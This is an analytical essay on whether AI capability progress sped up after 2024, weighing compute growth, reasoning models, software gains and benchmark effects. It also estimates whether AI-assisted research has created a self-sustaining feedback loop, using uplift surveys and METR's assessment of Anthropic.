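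Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the performance of the largest clusters doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. The total computation used in training runs could grow faster than that because the runs also got longer.

The change is clearest in capital spending. According to their accounts, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about as much in 2023 as in 2022, then over 50 percent more in 2024. Tom's Hardware reports that they spent about $410 billion in 2025 and plan to spend about $725 billion in 2026, a rise of 77 percent. But this money also pays for warehouses, buildings and power equipment, and a data centre commonly takes a year or more to build. Most of the compute that companies paid for in 2024 therefore arrived too late to explain a speed-up that began that spring.

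### How much extra compute would it have taken?

We can also test the compute explanation using the relationship between ECI scores and training compute. Cunningham and colleagues found that a score rises by about 6.5 points when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so a tenfold increase adds about 15 points. They used this estimate for a different purpose, so the calculation that follows is not theirs.

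After April 2024, the best score rose about 7.1 points a year faster than before. If each e-fold increase in training compute adds 6.5 points, compute's yearly growth factor would have had to triple to explain the acceleration alone (7.1 / 6.5 ≈ 1.1, and e^1.1 ≈ 3). If compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year, it would have had to grow about 13-fold a year from 2024, which is far faster than any public estimate.

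This estimate assumes that compute has the same effect at every scale and that nothing else changed. It also attributes the whole relationship between compute and scores to compute, although newer models usually have better software too. If the 6.5 points include some gains from better software, the true effect of compute is smaller, and compute would have had to grow even faster. If the true figure were 10 points, the growth factor would still have had to double. The compute explanation is most plausible if the acceleration was much smaller than it seems. If progress sped up only from 10 to 13 points a year, compute growth of about 7-fold a year would be enough.

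Compute growth of 4.5-fold a year should add almost 10 points a year by itself, but the best score rose by only 8.3 points a year before April 2024, even though software was improving too. One possible reason is that the leading developers didn't release a much larger model for some time after GPT-4. If so, a pause in scaling made progress unusually slow in the earlier period, and some of the later acceleration was a return to the normal pace.

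Comparing individual models avoids this problem. The table applies the figure of 6.5 to pairs of models whose training compute Epoch has estimated. It excludes models whose compute Epoch inferred from benchmark scores, because including them would make the test circular.

| Older and newer model | Compute of the newer model relative to the older | Change in ECI predicted from compute | Actual change in ECI |
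|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B and Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 2.6 times | +6 | +4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 1.3 times | +1.5 | +12 |
| GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) | 3.1 times | +7 | +24 |
| GPT-4 (2023) and gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 0.23 times | −9 | +14 |
| Grok 4 and GPT-5 (both 2025) | 0.13 times | −13 | +3 |

The two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, answer without reasoning at length first, and the newer one gained fewer points over the older one than compute predicts. In every other pair, the newer model can reason at length, and it gained more points than compute predicts.

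The excess is about 10 points for the two Claude models and at least 15 for the other pairs. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 also reasons at length but scored below GPT-5 despite using over seven times as much compute.

The estimates are rough, and GPT-5's training compute could be anywhere from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations. But even at the highest value, compute would account for only about 15 of the 24 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4.

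Compute could also have sped up progress indirectly, by letting researchers run more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. If that relationship holds, both would have to grow ninefold a year to explain the acceleration. With staff still tripling and compute making up two thirds of research effort, research compute would have to grow about 16-fold a year. OpenAI's total compute grew about 3.7-fold a year after the release of ChatGPT. A sudden jump in experiments could speed up progress for a while with less compute, so the indirect effect is harder to rule out than the direct one.

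### Reasoning models

The leading alternative explanation is that developers found a better way to use compute. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. In Epoch AI's tests, predictions were most accurate when reasoning and non-reasoning models had separate trends. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

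o1-preview came out five months after the best-fitting date for the acceleration, which seems slightly too late to explain it. But Epoch fitted two lines that had to meet, so they couldn't represent a sudden jump, and a jump in late 2024 would have pulled the meeting point earlier. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up in October 2024, by about 40 percent according to Epoch's estimate.

DeepSeek's models suggest that a little extra training can lengthen a model's time horizon. The company built its reasoning model, R1, by further training an existing model, V3. Epoch AI estimates that this raised total compute by only 18 percent. The time horizon rose from 18 minutes for V3 to 27 minutes for R1, but the ranges for the two overlap a lot, so the evidence is only suggestive.

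Reinforcement learning compute could therefore grow very fast at first without much effect on total training compute. Suppose it makes up 1 percent of a training run. Making it ten times larger raises the total by 9 percent, and a second tenfold increase raises the total by another 83 percent. A third would make the whole run 5.5 times as large as it was after the second. For a short period, developers could increase reinforcement learning compute much faster than their supply of chips was growing. In that limited sense, faster compute growth may have sped up progress.

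This can't last once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of each run. Epoch thinks xAI may have used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 for this reason.

Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer a question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got its ECI score with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, and some of its 12-point gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet must have come from this. Developers can't keep making answers ten times longer every year, because customers would have to wait and pay for them.

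### Better software or easier benchmarks?

Faster progress in algorithms and data could also explain the acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that software efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, compared with the older estimate of 3-fold. That difference is about the size needed to explain the acceleration.

But this match is weaker evidence than it looks. The newer estimate includes training after pretraining and the older one doesn't, so comparing them doesn't show that software progress tripled. Researchers also usually measure software progress as the improvement not explained by compute. If scores rise faster while compute grows at the same rate, measured software progress therefore goes up, whether the cause is a new algorithm, better data, longer answers or training aimed at the benchmarks.

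That last possibility could make the acceleration look more general than it is. The measures that show faster progress mostly test programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. On WeirdML, where progress didn't speed up, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI cautions that it has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change.

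*General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, goes further and compares the ECI to IQ. A rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 85 to 100, and the size of each step depends on modelling assumptions. On this view, "twice as fast" may not have a clear meaning. The objection is right about the exact ratio, but growth in the time horizon, which uses a more natural unit, also sped up. Benchmark effects probably explain some but not all of the measured acceleration.

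### Was AI already speeding up its own development?

AI assistance can't explain much of the change in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even in February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, studies had not clearly established that AI made engineers more productive.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the later speed-up, The Indian Express reports. METR's best guess is that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up at Anthropic by October 2026, though other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to know by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

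Some outsiders still suspect that faster growth in compute caused the speedup. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Anthropic's compute may have risen above its trend for this one model, in which case progress would slow again afterwards. If Mythos Preview did use 10^27 operations, that was about 29 times as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 14 months earlier, which would add about 22 ECI points by the earlier calculation. But Sonnet was Anthropic's mid-sized model and Mythos belongs to a new, larger tier, so comparing the two exaggerates how fast the company's largest training runs were growing.

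METR's conclusion deserves more weight because METR saw Anthropic's actual compute figures, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the important evidence. Globaia also cites an analysis by the publication Scheme, which argues that a one-time jump and a self-reinforcing loop fit METR's data equally well. If a single larger training run caused the jump, Scheme estimates the real speed-up at 1.2-fold to 1.5-fold.

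### Which data would separate the causes?

The most useful data would be the training compute of every leading model since 2024, with separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish both. If reinforcement learning compute grew a hundredfold while total compute stayed on trend, the speed-up of 2024 would look like a temporary gain from moving compute to reinforcement learning, which had been neglected.

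Developers could measure the effect of longer reasoning by testing the same model with different reasoning limits. They could separate the effects of software and compute by training a 2023 design and a 2026 design at several sizes. This would also show how much the newer design depends on large training runs. New tests outside programming and mathematics would help show how much of the acceleration comes from training aimed at familiar benchmarks.

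A company could measure AI's contribution by comparing the progress of research teams with different levels of access to its newest models. Dates alone are not enough to isolate that contribution, because Anthropic gained better models, more chips and more staff at the same time.

### What would happen if compute growth slowed?

Even if compute didn't cause the acceleration, progress could slow substantially if compute stopped growing. At 6.5 points per e-fold, compute growth of 4.5-fold a year accounts for almost 10 of the 15 points that the best score has been gaining each year, though comparisons between individual models suggest a smaller share.

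In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how growth in compute affects time horizons. In their model, horizons depend on training compute and algorithms, and improving algorithms also requires spending on compute. Since horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates between 2019 and 2025, they conclude that the two growth rates must be proportional.

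Suppose horizons double every 7 months while compute grows 4.5-fold a year. If compute growth slowed to 2.1-fold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, horizons would double every 14 months. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours would then take about four years instead of two. Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker find that models would reach a one-month horizon at 80 percent reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

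Their model rules out a software-driven intelligence explosion by assumption, so it can't be used to determine whether one would make up for slower compute growth. The events of 2024 are also hard to reconcile with strict proportionality, because horizons started growing faster even though growth in training compute did not speed up. The forecast is better read as a warning about how long the delay could be if software progress depends heavily on compute.

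Compute growth will eventually have to slow, because spending can't keep tripling. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, and three more years of tripling would bring that to $1.35 trillion in 2029. Cheaper chips would let compute grow somewhat faster than spending. Cunningham and colleagues also mention local opposition, which led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

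Rising revenue could postpone the slowdown. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of the recent rise came from Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year and accounted for a growing share of the total. If that continued, companies could pay for faster compute growth for a few more years, provided chip factories and power suppliers could keep up.

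## Are the feedback loops strong enough today?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research, but the companies doing that research also add staff and chips every year. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue without that growth. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be for self-sustaining acceleration, and concluded that the feedback was still too weak but getting stronger.

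### Three links in the loop

In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, and progress keeps accelerating by itself if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is r in the earlier growth equation. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1. They set the effect of efficiency on capability at 6.5, the number of ECI points that come with each 2.7-fold increase in training compute. They assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute, so a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points.

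Nobody has measured the link from capability to research effort, so they work out how strong it would have to be. Gaining one ECI point takes algorithms that are about 15 percent better (1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15), so each point must raise research effort by at least 15 percent or progress will slow down. An increase of that size lets the company find the next 15 percent at the same pace, even though ideas have become harder to find. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15 percent more productive.

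### How much is one point worth?

Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI made people more productive. In April 2026, Anthropic staff reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain in a survey for the system card, the report accompanying Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At 15 percent a point, staff would have become more than nine times as productive.

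The true figure may be much lower than 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and it applies only to the human part of research effort. If compute makes up two thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, making people four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 percent per point. The calculation also combines a survey about Mythos Preview with the score of Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher, each point adds less than calculated.

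However, a two-year average can hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose the first 8 of the 16 points added nothing because the models still made too many mistakes to save anyone time. The last 8 would then have produced the whole fourfold gain, at 19 percent a point, which is above the threshold.

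The threshold is just as uncertain. If research effort triples each year but software efficiency improves tenfold, as Epoch AI now estimates, the threshold falls to 7 percent a point, so 9 percent would be enough. Epoch's range for the efficiency improvement is 2-fold to 50-fold, which puts the threshold between 4 and 24 percent. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

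Research budgets offer another way to estimate how much one ECI point raises total research effort. If companies spend efficiently, an input's share of the budget indicates how much it contributes. Older data suggest that one ECI point is worth about 15 to 30 percent more AI workers. For a point to raise total research effort by 15 percent, companies would then have to spend half of their research budget on running AI researchers if the true value is 30 percent, and all of it if the true value is 15 percent. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments.

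### Can we trust reports of uplift?

Most of the evidence on uplift comes from asking people how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues cite the first three results in the table, and The Indian Express reports the fourth, from METR's assessment of Anthropic.

| Evidence | Participants | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| METR trial, early 2025 | Experienced open-source developers | Below 1 (tasks took 19 percent longer) |
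| METR survey, early 2026 | Technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Mythos Preview system card, April 2026 | Anthropic staff | About 4 times |
| Informal polls and interviews, autumn 2026 | Anthropic staff using its best internal model | About 12 times |

Only the 2025 trial measured the time people took. It randomised which tasks developers could use AI for, and afterwards the developers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster. Its tools are long out of date, so it is weak evidence about uplift in 2026, but it shows how wrong people can be about their own productivity. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for this reason, and also for its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

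People may also count work they would never have done without AI. An engineer who has an agent build ten charts in an hour might say she got a week's work done, even if she needed only one of them.

Changes in reported uplift between surveys may be more reliable than the levels, if people exaggerate by about the same factor each time. Anthropic staff reported half as much uplift a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. If "a few months" means three or four, and capability was rising at the 29 points a year that METR found, reported uplift doubled while capability rose 7 to 10 points. Uplift then grew by 7 to 10 percent per point, so even these reports of very high uplift don't put the feedback loop above the 15 percent threshold.

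### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

Anthropic applies a different test in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the test is met only if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation by AI is a plausible cause.

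By September 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5-fold or more, and a card for one of the company's Haiku models gave about 1.7-fold, according to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, METR published its estimate of 1.9-fold. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

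Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, but METR's central figures leave room for doubt. If AI caused 80 percent of a 1.9-fold speed-up, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic has promised its own analysis of whether it meets the policy's definition.

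Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* recounts some sceptics' objection that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but extra chips for experiments could still have contributed.

Even a confirmed doubling wouldn't mean that the loop could sustain itself. At 9 percent a point, the product of the three elasticities is about 0.6, so a 1 percent improvement by people and new chips grows to a total of 2.5 percent before the feedback fades. Software progress would eventually become 2.5 times as fast as without AI, but only while staff and chips kept growing at their old rate. If they stopped growing, progress would slow. METR's finding and the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues can therefore both be right.

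### The case that the loop is far too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' 9 percent is too low by a factor of less than two, but counting only the human part of research gives 3 percent, which is too low by a factor of five.

Naam also argues that benchmarks exaggerate how well AI does real research. In OpenAI's internal data for the first seven months of 2026, agents completed, without human help, 86 percent of tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes. Their success rate fell to 80 percent on tasks of about 15 minutes. On METR's benchmark, Mythos Preview reached 80 percent on tasks of three hours. Naam extrapolates from ECI scores that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would reach 80 percent on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long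 as in OpenAI's internal data.

He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. The 15-minute figure could also change a lot under a slightly different definition of human help, because success on even the shortest tasks was only six percentage points above the cut-off. People may also step in because they have changed their minds about what they want.

The feedback loop doesn't require agents to work alone. An agent that needs one correction during an eight-hour task can still save a researcher most of a day. METR similarly objected that Anthropic's February risk report had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

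Naam's argument about diminishing returns is harder to answer. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviews experiments in which many agents work in parallel. Adding agents sped up work on many problems but helped much less with harder ones, and the gains sometimes stopped altogether. If AI research resembles these experiments, running a thousand times as many agents would add far less than a thousand times as much research effort. Better models could still help with problems where adding copies of the same model doesn't.

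Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises two further arguments. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last, and conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies, in effect, that past returns are a poor guide to future ones. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 OpenAI reported that AI had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Patel expects a similar jump in AI research, which he thinks also rewards persistence and has many easy discoveries left.

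Naam's September article also argued that progress showed no sign of accelerating, but METR's assessment has weakened that point. According to thezvi, the public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but Anthropic's unreleased models no longer do.

### What do people expect?

| Source | Date | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters in a METR pilot study | August 2025 | 8 percent chance (superforecasters) or 20 percent (experts) that growth in effective compute triples by 2029 |
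| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | May 2026 | 60 percent chance of AI that could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | Productivity gains are still below the threshold, but newer systems are probably approaching it |
| Naam | September 2026 | The loop is five to ten times too weak |
| Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds as a naive extrapolation implies |

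These forecasts concern different events. Clark's is about what AI will be able to do, and an AI could build its successor without speeding up progress. An essay he co-wrote, which Anthropic published in June, described fully autonomous self-improvement as "not inevitable". The forecasts in the METR study are about a tripling of the pace, which could happen without a self-sustaining loop if AI made a large one-time contribution. The study's participants also answered before most of the rise in reported uplift.

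Chan and colleagues' view adds little independent evidence, because it relies on Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. Clark is also one of their co-authors. They disagree with Naam mainly about how quickly the link from capability to research effort is strengthening, which neither side has measured directly.

### Which measurements would settle it?

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 indicators, many of them about safety and human oversight. Together with the data that Cunningham and colleagues request, four kinds of measurement would do the most to show how strong the loop is:

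- The yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, both for training models and for running them.
- The division of research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers, along with the growth of each.
- The research output of similar teams that use models with different ECI scores.
- The time researchers spend on each activity, which tracking software could record automatically.

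The first two would give the return to research, and the third would give the missing link directly. A company could randomly assign the models, but the effect of a single ECI point would be hard to measure, so the test would be much easier with models ten points apart. If each point raised research productivity by 9 percent, the better model would make research about 2.4 times as productive, and at 15 percent a point, four times as productive. The company would have to count finished improvements to its models, since lines of code or hours saved could repeat the errors of the surveys. Time records would show whether people's remaining work was shrinking or had shifted to reviewing AI output.

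Companies treat some of these figures as trade secrets. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments confidentially collect data on compute use and spending, possibly as industry-wide totals. Outsiders can already estimate staff numbers and some compute use from public sources, but only the companies can compare teams that use unreleased models.
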